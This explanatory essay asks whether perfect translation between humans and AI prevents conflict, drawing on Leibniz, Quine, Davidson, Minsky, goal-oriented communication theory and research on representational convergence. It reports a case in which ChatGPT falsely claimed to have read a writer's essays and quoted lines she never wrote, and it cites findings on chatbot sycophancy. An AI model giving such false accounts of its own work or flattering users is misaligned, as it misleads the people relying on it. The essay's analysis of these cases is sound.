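# Does mutual understanding between humans and AI systems prevent conflict, or hide disagreement?

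## What is claimed for perfect translation between minds, and what is said against it?

Translation between minds puts one mind's meaning, or the information in its internal states, into terms another mind can use. People do this whenever they explain themselves, and researchers are now trying to do it between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which work internally with numbers rather than words. Some writers hope that good enough translation would prevent conflict between humans and AI. Critics answer that two parties can understand each other perfectly and still want opposite things.

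The dispute depends on the difference between misunderstanding and disagreement. A misunderstanding occurs when one party is wrong about what the other means, believes or wants. Parties disagree when they differ in what they believe or want, whether or not they know it. For example, if two neighbours fall out because one says "I'll move the fence" as an offer and the other takes it as a threat, they have a misunderstanding. They have a disagreement if they each want the same strip of land. A disagreement is hidden when at least one party fails to notice it because their words or choices have matched so far.

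### The argument in premises

The hopeful case fits in three lines:

1. Conflict comes from misunderstanding.
2. Full translation removes misunderstanding.
3. So full translation removes conflict.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 covers all conflict. If misunderstanding causes only some conflicts, or makes others worse, then full translation removes or softens those and leaves the rest. Hardly anyone would deny this weaker claim, so most of the argument is about how much of the world's conflict misunderstanding causes or worsens. Another objection is that nobody could ever produce a full translation, because two minds may differ so much that neither has terms for what the other means. This objection disputes neither premise, but if it is right, the conclusion would never apply.

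Critics of premise 1 point to opposed goals and to the bargaining account of war, on which two sides that know each other's aims may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Critics of premise 2 say a translation can be accurate sentence by sentence and still mislead the listener. The two sides may use the same word for different concepts (a concept mismatch), or a fluent translation may make the listener too sure of what the speaker intends. A more radical objection to premise 1 is that some misunderstandings keep the peace, so clearing them up would start fights.

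Present-day versions of the hope are usually more modest than line 3. AI-ALOE, an American research institute for AI in adult learning, summarises a paper in which Winnie Street suggests that AI systems able to infer people's mental states could define an ambiguous human goal in a form that a machine can achieve. This applies premise 2 to a favourable case, where only one person's goal is involved. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, goes further and writes of a "translation challenge between seemingly incompatible worldviews" inside organisations. One of her examples is an engineering team that puts technical elegance first while the sales team puts something else first. But these teams differ in their priorities, and even if they explained themselves completely, they might still want to spend the same budget on different things.

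### Leibniz, Zamenhof and Adams

The wish to end quarrels by repairing language is centuries old. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, planned a "universal characteristic", a system of written signs that would stand directly for ideas rather than words. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012) explains that each simple idea would have a sign, and each complex idea a combination of signs that reflected how it was composed. Fixed rules would govern how signs could be rearranged and replaced, as in algebra, so a fallacy would appear as an error in calculation. Leibniz blamed the endless disputes in universities on ordinary language, because people can shift between senses of a word without noticing. If every sign had only one sense, he thought, two philosophers who disagreed could say "Let us calculate!" and settle the matter with pen and paper.

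Leibniz compared the universal language of the English bishop John Wilkins to the symbols of chemistry, which only represented things, and his own plan to algebra, which let people reason. On Couturat's account, the calculus covers whatever reason alone can discover, even an angel's reason, and Leibniz hoped to include metaphysics and ethics. Reason alone cannot discover how much rain will fall in October or what a particular person happens to want, so the calculus does not cover these. His picture of two calculators also assumes that both want the right answer, so it offers little for dealing with a disputant who would rather win.

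Leibniz held that signs are arbitrary but the relations among them are not. The number ten is written differently in decimal and binary, but the truths of arithmetic are the same in both. He concluded that two systems of signs that express the same reality must correspond to each other. Anyone who hopes to translate between very different minds relies on a similar argument, and must also assume that both systems express the same reality.

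Ludwik Zamenhof (1859–1917), the eye doctor who created Esperanto, grew up in Białystok. In a letter that Jordan (2018) reproduces in English in *Esperanto*, he recalled that the town's Russians, Poles, Germans and Jews each spoke a separate language and treated the others as enemies. Living there convinced him that the diversity of languages was "the single, or at least the primary, force" dividing humanity. In December 1878 he and his school friends celebrated an early version of his language with an anthem that called on the hatred between nations to fall. He published the finished language in 1887, basing it on what he called its "inner idea", which Haggin (2023) sums up as the belief that a neutral language would make way for peace and mutual understanding.

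Even so, Zamenhof did not rely only on premise 1. Korzhenkov's biography *Zamenhof* (2009) reports that he called Esperanto only a part of his larger aim of uniting humanity. Madella (2019) describes another of his ideas, that people's languages reveal them as foreign to each other as soon as they speak, even if they never mention politics. If that is right, language divides people partly by marking who belongs to which group, and neighbours can hate each other even when they understand every word. A neutral second language might weaken that mark, but a device that translated each person's speech into the listener's own language might well leave it in place. A shared language does not guarantee peace either, since English speakers fought each other in the American Civil War.

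In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), perfect translation causes wars. Anyone who puts a small creature called the Babel fish in one ear understands anything said in any language. The passage, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Political Science Fiction* (2005), says that by removing all barriers to communication, the fish has caused "more and bloodier wars than anything else in the history of creation". Adams is joking and doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that people who understand each other's speech can also understand each other's insults, or learn that they both claim the same planet. Perfect translation also has serious defenders. Cardiff University's *An Existentialist Challenge to the Babel Fish* grants that advanced translation technology could remove the barriers facing people who need a doctor or a lawyer but don't speak the country's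 official language. In those cases, the failure of communication is most of the problem, and premise 1 looks sound.

### Language models and activations

Many of the AI systems in this debate are language models or have one at their core. A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. To write an answer, the computer picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights on a vast body of text until the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

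Developers then train the network further on human judgements. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe this stage as selecting outputs to suit a model of what human raters prefer. They link it to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one point while processing text. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model. Each layer then computes a new list for every token from that token's previous list and those of the tokens before it. In the sentence "The supply is safe", the list at "safe" depends on "supply" by the middle layers, and it would be different in "The bank vault is safe". Activations change with every text, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed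 after training.

Engineers don't decide what each number in an activation stands for. But the computer holds all these numbers, so researchers with access to the model can record, compare and overwrite them, which nobody can do with a whole human brain. A translator can therefore work on both the sentences a model outputs and the activations behind them, though the two may not agree.

### What was said, believed and wanted

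"Understanding" someone can mean grasping what they said, what they believe or what they want. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (Osovsky, 2026) describes a related distinction in Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch's 1983 model of reading, in which a reader represents the text, the situation it describes and the intentions behind the text.

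A listener can understand every word and still miss the meaning. SF Encyclopedia's entry *universal translator* describes "Darmok", a 1991 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which a device translates an alien people's words perfectly, but their meaning still has to be deciphered because it depends on allusions to their history.

A real case shows the opposite failure, in which the sentences are clear but the listener still ends up wrong about the speaker. Stone and Stojnić retell it from a blog post of June 2025. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link, and it praised a "stunning piece" that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading, it insisted that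 it had read every word and quoted lines that she had never written. Pressed again, it said that it could usually read articles on the site Medium but that another site, Substack, was more restricted, though it had not read the Medium articles either.

Guinzburg understood every sentence ChatGPT wrote. Stone and Stojnić argue that the sentences could be false because they had their ordinary English meaning, and that this requires no mind or intention in the machine. Philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice disagree because they think meaningful speech depends on an intention to communicate. On either view, understanding the sentences gave her no reliable information about the system that produced them. This was ChatGPT in early 2025, and a later system might well open the links, but any version can produce a clear sentence that gives a false account of the system itself.

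In *TwoMinds*, the proposal for a Wharton research project, Schweitzer and Cooney write that machines can now model people's preferences and predict their behaviour but struggle to understand what people mean and intend. They give this as the reason for their study and report no results. If they are right, a machine could be good at guessing what a person will choose but poor at following what the person says.

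"Believes" and "wants" can serve as shorthand when describing an AI system. In this thin sense, a system believes that rain is coming if its internal states represent rain as coming and its choices depend on that representation. It wants a full reservoir if its choices tend to keep the reservoir full across many circumstances. The argument about conflict does not depend on whether the system has beliefs or desires in any richer sense.

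### Common ground

Suppose that each side has grasped the other on all three levels. They may still fail to work together, because neither knows that the other has understood. What they need is common ground: what all the parties to a conversation accept, and know that the others accept. (To accept something is weaker than to believe it. Negotiators can accept a figure for the sake of the discussion.)

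In a hypothetical city, an AI system runs the reservoir. The council tells it to keep the water below the spillway on Saturday because a repair crew will be standing there. The system understands the instruction and changes its schedule, but the crew would be foolish to climb down without knowing this, so the system sends a confirmation. If the confirmation gets lost, the crew will stay at home, and lowering the water will waste a week's supply. The system therefore needs to know that the crew knows. The crew can reply, but the reply could get lost too, and over an unreliable line no number of messages can completely remove the uncertainty. People usually avoid this problem by meeting in one room, where everyone can see that everyone else has heard.

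Premise 2 must therefore guarantee more than correct translation in each direction. Each party must also be able to tell that the translation was correct and that the other party knows it was. This is hard with a chatbot because it can say "Understood" without having understood, and Guinzburg received several assurances that were about as unreliable.

### Three quarrels over one reservoir

Suppose now that the line is reliable, and that the council and the system have agreed on a single instruction: "keep the supply safe".

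In the first summer, the council and the system quarrel over the word "safe". The council means that the water must be fit to drink. The system has been treating "safe" as "unlikely to run out", so it holds back water that the council wanted to use for flushing out algae. When the council explains what it meant, the system opens the gates. Translation settles this quarrel completely because the system already gives clean water priority whenever an instruction asks for it and has no other stake in the matter.

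A year later, the two sides disagree about a fact. Both now use "safe" to mean clean water with no more than a 1-in-100 chance of running out before the autumn rains. The system puts the chance at 3 in 100 and proposes banning garden sprinklers. The council's engineers put it at 1 in 200 and refuse. Each side can state the other's view exactly. Translation can still show why the estimates differ, which is that the engineers use fifty years of rainfall records and the system gives most weight to the last ten years. Leibniz's disputants could then check each other's arithmetic, but they would need evidence about the weather to decide which record is the better guide to this autumn.

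The last quarrel is over a goal. The two sides agree on the meaning of every word and on the forecast, which now puts the chance of a shortage under normal use at 1 in 50. The council will take that chance to keep the parks green and the farms in business. The system's choices all minimize the risk, whatever happens to the farms. Perfect translation would give the council an accurate account of this, and give the system an accurate account of what the council is willing to risk, but they would still disagree about the gates. To end the quarrel, one side must give way, the two must strike a bargain, or the council must change the system. Translation is valuable for showing the council that it has to choose, but it doesn't settle which option the council should take.

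None of these quarrels would come up during several wet years in a row. The reservoir would be full and clean, the sprinklers would run, and the council and the system would still agree, in the same words, to keep the supply safe.

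## Can two very different minds be translated into each other's terms at all?

A dry summer would reveal that the council and the system at the reservoir have different goals. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) argued that two translations can differ even though no observable behavior would ever favor one over the other. If he was right, it is unclear what a "full translation" would be, because several incompatible translations could all be full.

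### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine set out the argument in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, and a local says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, then tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting whether the local says yes or no (she also has to guess which sounds mean yes and no). In the end she knows that he says yes in exactly the situations where an English speaker would say yes to "Rabbit?".

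She still doesn't know that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might refer to undetached rabbit parts, or to brief stages of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and its current stage, and pointing at one of these means pointing at the others too.

The obvious remedy is to ask about sameness. She points at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asks whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to settle the matter, since an ear is not a foot. But she has to ask in the local language, so she must already have decided which local expression means "is the same as". A rival linguist could translate that expression as "belongs with", a possibility that Quine raised in a later essay, *Ontological Relativity* (1968). The rival then makes matching changes elsewhere, and the two manuals predict the same answers:

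| Question to the local | First manual | Rival manual | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai?", with a rabbit in view | Is a rabbit there? | Is an undetached rabbit part there? | Yes |
| "Same gavagai?", pointing at the ear and foot of one rabbit | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Does this rabbit part belong with that one? | Yes |
| "Same gavagai?", pointing at the ears of two rabbits | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Does this rabbit part belong with that one? | No |
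| "How many gavagai?", with two rabbits in view | How many rabbits are there? | How many groups of rabbit parts that belong together are there? | Two |

Quine concluded that rival translation manuals can fit everything speakers say or would say if asked, yet contradict each other, and that no fact makes one of them right. Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no different from the rest of science, where the evidence always fits more than one theory. Quine answered that a physical theory can fit all the evidence and still be wrong about the particles, but even a complete and correct physics would not determine which manual is right. On his view, then, reading a machine's activations would give the linguist more evidence without settling what "gavagai" refers to.

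Gareth Evans, in *Identity and Predication* (1975), attacked the rival manuals themselves. Suppose the locals refuse to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", they should agree, because the foot is a white rabbit part. The rival linguist can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but the locals also use the word for clouds and huts, so he needs another rule. Each repair makes his manual longer and makes it harder to believe that anyone learned the language that way as a child. This is a good reason to prefer "rabbit", though Quine could accept it as a reason of convenience.

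Quine's rival translation manuals are harmless for someone who only wants to avoid conflict. Both fit everything the speakers will ever say, so a treaty about hunting rabbits would work the same way under either. Two translations are dangerous when they fit all the behaviour seen so far but predict different behaviour in the future.

### Davidson's charity

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) took up Quine's imaginary field trip and asked how an interpreter gets started. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he pointed out that whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. The interpreter observes only which sentences the speaker holds true, so working out both meaning and belief is like solving one equation with two unknowns.

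Davidson fixed one of the unknowns by assuming that speakers mostly believe truths, as the interpreter judges truth. This assumption is called the principle of charity. In his example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. If the interpreter assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather around him, each such case is evidence that "Es regnet" is true, when Kurt says it, if and only if it is raining near him at the time. From many cases like this, the interpreter builds a theory with a finite number of rules that gives the conditions under which any sentence of the language is true.

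A charitable interpreter can still conclude that a speaker is mistaken. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts, but the position of the smaller mast differs. The friend may have misjudged where that mast stands, or he may use "yawl" to mean ketch. If his eyesight is good and the boat is close, the interpreter will probably decide that he uses the word differently.

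Davidson used the same reasoning to deny that a language could be wholly untranslatable. Someone who believes in such a language must say that its speakers hold many true sentences that no one could translate into our language. Davidson asked what "true" could mean here. The best account he knew, by the logician Alfred Tarski, requires a theory of truth to state the conditions under which each sentence is true. When we state those conditions in our own language, we are translating the sentence, so without translation we can't understand what it would mean for the sentence to be true. Davidson added that any evidence that we could never interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech.

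Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a community of people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could reason as Davidson does and conclude that nobody has thoughts they could not understand. They would be wrong, because adults understand general relativity. Nagel argues that some other mind may likewise have thoughts we could not understand, and I don't see how Davidson's appeal to Tarski rules this out. It shows that we could not say what such a mind's truths were, which is a limit on us. Still, the nine-year-olds and the adults could talk about dinner and the weather, so translation between them would fail only in part.

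Davidson accepted that translation can partly fail, but he thought such failures give no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. When a speaker accepts a sentence that the interpreter rejects, the interpreter can record a disagreement or change the translation to remove it. The principle of charity favours changing the translation. Davidson's reason was that people can disagree about rabbits only if they share enough beliefs about rabbits to be talking about the same thing. But an interpreter who applies the principle too eagerly will treat real disagreements as differences in vocabulary.

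How safe it is to interpret a speaker charitably depends on why the interpreter expects agreement. Kurt stands in the same rain as the interpreter, has similar senses and gets wet if he is wrong. A chatbot gives the interpreter weaker grounds for expecting agreement. Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter both start with the sentences a speaker accepts, and assume that the speaker's surroundings prompt this acceptance. Stone and Stojnić cite findings from 2024 that many chatbots backed away from correct answers when users challenged them and often repeated users' mistaken assumptions. A system with that habit will tend to say yes to "Gavagai?" whenever the questioner seems to hope for a yes. An interpreter who charitably assumes that the system is right will then attribute his own opinions to it.

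He can guard against this by hiding what he hopes to hear and asking the same question in several ways. That is harder when a chatbot describes itself, because people usually accept a speaker's account of what he is doing. ChatGPT's claim that it would read Amanda Guinzburg's essays as an editor does invited this kind of charity. Stone and Stojnić connect the case with the ELIZA effect, users' tendency to believe that a conversational program has far more complex abilities than it does. The effect is named after a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, which used simple pattern matching to turn users' remarks into follow-up questions. Stone and Stojnić propose an alternative answer that would have told Guinzburg to expect a summary of the statistical patterns that most distinguish her writing.

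In *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), Davidson extended the principle of charity from beliefs to values, arguing that an interpreter must also find that the other person cares about largely the same things. This is a fair starting point among humans, who all need food and company. But an interpreter who applies it to a mind with a different origin assumes an answer to what he most needs to find out, which is whether that mind shares his values.

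### Minsky on scarce resources

Interpreting another mind charitably would be safer if minds with nothing else in common still had reasons to think alike. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that people could converse with beings from another planet because all problem-solvers face the same limits on space, time and materials. A creature with endless time could try every possible action, but one with limited time needs shortcuts. Minsky argued that such a creature will break hard problems into subgoals, describe objects by their parts and relations, and plan the outline of a job before the details. It will also have symbols for causes, memories of similar problems and a way of allocating scarce resources.

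Minsky then asked whether these were an arbitrary few among countless other ways of solving problems. His answer, which he called the sparseness principle, is that some ideas are so much simpler than anything else with similar uses that every search will find them first. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, had tested this on Turing machines, which are short lists of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. They went through the first few thousand possible machines in order. Some stopped at once, many erased their input and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky inferred that an alien mind would find our arithmetic long before it found a similar system.

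This helps both the linguist and the charitable interpreter. A creature that has little memory and must catch its food does better tracking one rabbit than several hundred rabbit parts, so "rabbit" is the linguist's better guess. The interpreter has grounds to assume that the speaker is right about simple arithmetic, about what causes what, and that using something up leaves less of it.

The support is uneven, though. Minsky himself called his arguments very weak, and a few thousand tiny machines are a small sample for conclusions about minds. *Humans in Funny Suits*, a forum essay about film and television aliens, makes fun of the idea that convergent evolution would give aliens human bodies. On Earth, a kangaroo looks less like a person than a chimpanzee does, and a frog looks even less like one. The more closely animals are related to us, the more they resemble us, even though all of them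 have had to find food and escape predators. Shared problems produce shared solutions only where few solutions work. Arithmetic may be such a case, but there are many workable ways to raise offspring or divide a territory.

Even minds that share ideas may find it hard to build a shared language. Chomsky expected an alien language to break the grammatical rules that he believes are inborn in humans, so people would have to work it out slowly, the way physicists study nature. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal was more hopeful, and in 1960 he published Lincos, a language for radio messages that could describe mathematics, physics and simple stories. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, object that Freudenthal relied on a "humanlike" recipient, who would interpret the messages roughly as he intended and could learn every concept from a list of examples.

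Researchers can now measure how far the concepts of people and AI systems overlap. But even a complete overlap would not give the two sides the same goals. Minsky said we could converse with aliens "provided they are motivated to cooperate", so he assumed a willingness to cooperate and did not derive it from scarcity. Any planner needs the concept of a goal, but planners can have different goals. Minsky's list also includes a problem-solver's concern for its own welfare. Two beings who have that concern and understand scarcity will both see that a tonne of copper used by one is unavailable to the other.

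### Success without shared meanings

The theoretical computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan set aside the question of whether two minds share meanings. They imagine a conversation between Alice, an extraterrestrial, and Bob, who lives on Earth. A third party gives them dictionaries that swap "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "counter-clockwise", and so on for every similar pair. Unless something outside the words reveals the swap, the whole conversation will make sense to both of them. (A round-trip test, in which researchers turn an activation into words and back to see whether the original returns, could miss a consistent swap for the same reason.) Juba and Sudan therefore count a conversation as successful if nobody could tell it apart from a successful one, and they accept the ambiguity of Quine's rival manuals as tolerable for engineering purposes.

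But if Bob wants directions to the station, the swap will come to light at the first corner. Juba and Sudan concluded that they had to begin with what Bob wants from the conversation. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, turned this into a general theory with a user, a server that may be able to help, and a world that contains everything else. The three exchange messages in rounds. The main terms are these:

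- A **goal** consists of a description of how the world may behave and a referee, which is a rule that classes each complete history of the world as a success or a failure. Goldreich and his co-authors concentrate on goals that tolerate a finite number of failures. A computer that prints pictures for ever succeeds, for example, if all but finitely many come out right.
- A **helpful server** is one with which at least one user strategy achieves the goal, whatever state things are in when they begin. The word describes what a suitable user could get out of the server and has nothing to do with kindness.
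- **Sensing** is a yes-or-no signal that the user computes from its own information. It is *safe* if a failing user keeps getting a "no", and *viable* if a user with the right server gets only "yes" after a while.

In their simplest example, there are two printers. One prints each bit it receives, and the other prints the opposite bit. Both are helpful, because a user who knew which printer was connected could get perfect results. But no single strategy works with both printers if the user never learns what was printed. If the user finds out after each bit whether it was right, one strategy works with both. The user starts by sending bits unchanged and, if the first one comes out wrong, reverses every later bit.

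The general method is the same with a longer list of possibilities:

1. The user puts all the strategies it might use in order. Each one amounts to a guess about how to interpret the server.
2. It follows the first strategy for a set number of rounds and ignores the signal, since things may need time to recover from whatever went wrong before.
3. After that it keeps the strategy for as long as the signal says "yes".
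4. At the first "no" it drops the strategy and goes on to the next, again with a period of grace.

The user eventually drops any interpretation that fails, because the signal is safe, and keeps the right one once it finds it, because the signal is viable. If the signal is reliable only most of the time, the user may drop a good interpretation by accident, so it keeps returning to earlier ones, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

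Goldreich and colleagues prove that one such user succeeds with every server in a class under three conditions. First, a program must be able to list the strategies. Second, for each server, some listed strategy must have a signal that is viable with that server and safe with every server in the class. Third, the user must be able to compute each strategy's signal and grace period. These conditions don't require the server to have concepts like the user's or mostly true beliefs. An interpreter who works this way needs charity only to suggest which guess to try first.

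The theorem also covers cases in which the two parties have different goals. If a good interpreter would let each party achieve its own goal, then each can achieve it without the interpreter, after a finite number of mistakes. This condition excludes most of what people fight over. A tourist who wants to get to the station can learn to follow a resident who is willing to direct her there. But if the resident wants her to end up in his brother's shop, the theorem doesn't apply, because even an interpreter wouldn't get her to the station.

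### What Bob can't check

In their 2007 paper, Juba and Sudan also prove a negative theorem about one kind of goal. Bob, a computer with limited time, needs the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, and Alice is far more powerful. She counts as helpful if some partner no faster than Bob could get the right answer from her at least two times in three, whatever anyone had said to her before. The last condition excludes an Alice who tosses a secret coin to decide whether to reverse each answer. Bob has no way to extract the information from her replies, even though they contain it.

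The dividing line is a class of problems called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is deciding who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Bob can't solve large cases himself, but he can test someone else's answer by asking them randomly chosen questions that will almost certainly expose a false claim. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof.

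Juba and Sudan show that, for the hardest problems in PSPACE, there is a Bob who gets the right answer with the help of any helpful Alice. He tries possible interpreters, uses each to cross-examine her, and accepts an answer only if it passes the examination. A wrong interpreter produces nonsense, which fails. Even an Alice who tries to deceive him makes him give a wrong answer at most a third of the time, and he can lower that limit by repeating the examination.

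The negative theorem covers problems outside PSPACE. If Bob's partner could be any Alice in a class that includes, for each member, every version of her that speaks in an efficiently reversible code, then every Bob with limited time fails with at least one Alice in the class. This Alice is helpful, and a partner who knew her code would get the right answer from her. Bob fails because he cannot tell her true answers from the false ones he gets by misreading her.

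Computer scientists already knew that PSPACE limits what Bob can learn from Alice when he understands her perfectly but doesn't trust her. Juba and Sudan's Bob may trust her completely, but he faces the same limit because he doesn't understand her. If he misreads an honest Alice, he can be misled just as he could by a liar, so he has to cross-examine her in the same way. I think this is the theory's most useful result for anyone who hopes that translation will bring peace, because it means the listener still has to check what he hears even when the other side has goodwill.

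Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, gives the example of a tourist in a city whose language she doesn't know. If she can't recognise her destination, any interpretation of a resident's directions will lead her somewhere, and she will never learn if she misread them. Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, calls a kind of sensing "inherently necessary" for devices that must work with certain varied populations of other devices.

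Some goals are an exception because they are so forgiving that the user needs no feedback. The right message only has to reach the world at some point in each session, and wrong messages do no harm. The user can then try more and more interpretations in every session, and the right one can take effect even if the others are wrong. At the reservoir, the user would send every command that might open the gate, which is acceptable only if none of them opens the spillway onto the repair crew. When a wrong attempt does damage, communication without a shared language works only for goals that the user can verify were met.

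### The price of the search

Even with a perfect check, the search can take far too long. Goldreich and colleagues imagine servers that ignore every message unless it begins with the right password. Each of these servers is helpful, since a user who knew the password would have no trouble. But for any goal that requires a server's help, and for any strategy the user may choose, there is a password of $\ell$ bits that forces the user to make at least

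$$2^{(\ell-3)/2}$$

errors. For a password of 43 bits, between five and six characters of ordinary text, that is $2^{20}$, or more than a million errors. Juba and Sudan find the same growth in their setting. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of PSPACE problems, Bob's running time rises exponentially with the length of the shortest program that could interpret Alice. Goldreich and colleagues say plainly that they don't recommend building such a user. They wanted to show what is possible in principle.

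Real conversations go faster because the parties start with something in common. Sudan notes that a sensible resident would say something like "straight, straight, straight, then right", which leaves the tourist few words to guess. He also reports work with Juba in which communication becomes more efficient as the two sides become more compatible. Another result he describes concerns a sender and receiver who share a coding method and have access to the same random bits, but differ about how likely each message is. If no message's probability differs between them by more than a factor of $2^{\Delta}$, the average message needs at most about $2\Delta$ bits, plus a constant, beyond the theoretical minimum for a sender and receiver who agree. So a moderate difference in expectations adds a few bits per message, while complete ignorance of the other's code can lead to a million mistakes. Communication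 doesn't in principle require the ideas that Minsky expected all intelligences to share, but without something like them the search would rarely finish in time to be useful.

What the user learns this way is also narrow. Sudan points out that the tourist will never learn words that don't come up when people give directions, and he doesn't count that as a failure, because she didn't need them. Juba and Sudan likewise don't conclude that Bob has learned Alice's language when he gets his answers. He has learned enough of it for one purpose. Similarly, the tourist could reach the station every day without learning what the residents think of tourists.

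Goldreich and colleagues allow a finite number of errors because their user can always recover and try again. At a reservoir, one of those errors could be a flood, which can't be undone. An operator learning an unfamiliar control system by trial would want to start with commands whose effects she could undo, and to watch the gauge after each one. The gauge reliably shows her whether the water is below the spillway this Saturday, but it can't yet show her whether the system will keep the water down in a year when doing so conflicts with another of its goals.

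## Do people and AI systems have concepts in common?

Minsky expected problem-solvers with limited time and memory to arrive at many of the same ideas. Researchers can look for something similar in neural networks by comparing which things two separately trained networks treat as alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks' representations are becoming more alike, even when the networks learn from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the world, and networks that learn enough from either should come to represent that world in similar ways.

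### Pictures and their captions

Two networks can't be compared number by number, because the tenth number in one network's activations has nothing to do with the tenth in another's. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions of those pictures to language models. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counted the items on both lists. With $n$ pictures and $k$ neighbours, the score is

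$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two models' lists for picture $i$. If both models place another lighthouse and a harbour near a picture of a lighthouse, and agree on nothing else, that picture scores 0.2. With about a thousand pictures, random lists would score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means fewer than two in ten neighbours were shared. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement reduced by noise or poor agreement. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike.

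Their explanation is close to Minsky's. Fewer arrangements of the world work for many tasks than for one, large networks are better at finding a good arrangement, and training favours simple ones. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. It does best when its similarity score for observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

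$$\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much more likely $a$ becomes when $b$ is nearby. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the captions for lightning and rain occur together exactly as often as the pictures do. A network that sees only pictures and a network that reads only captions will then learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. Huh and colleagues admit that it's hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

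Huh and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which models trained only on text placed colours at roughly the distances that people perceive between them. A network that has never seen red can therefore place it closer to orange than to green. But Huh and colleagues also warn that AI developers often try to imitate human thinking. If so, a human-like network may reflect its developers' choices more than anything that all intelligent systems must share.

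### How much of the agreement is real?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Other researchers doubt that the evidence is that strong.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that large networks can look alike by chance. On some measures, a network with longer activations scores higher even when it has nothing in common with the other network. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling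 could produce.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely the similarity between the two models still followed the language model's ability. For centered kernel alignment, which compares the models' whole tables of similarities between items, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

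Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even shared neighbours are weaker evidence of common concepts than they seem. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so both choices are sensible but don't match. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while the overlap between two vision models, or two language models, stayed stable. Vision and language models agreed on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same kind did, but they organised the items within each category differently.

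Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October with *From Plato to Aristotle*. They attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the test becoming stricter as a collection grows, because an item's ten nearest neighbours get closer to it. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays close to stable, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. They also question the correction for chance. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend in whole-table similarity (a correlation of 0.68 with model size) into a falling one (−0.85). They could predict this drop from features of the individual models, without comparing any two of them. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question.

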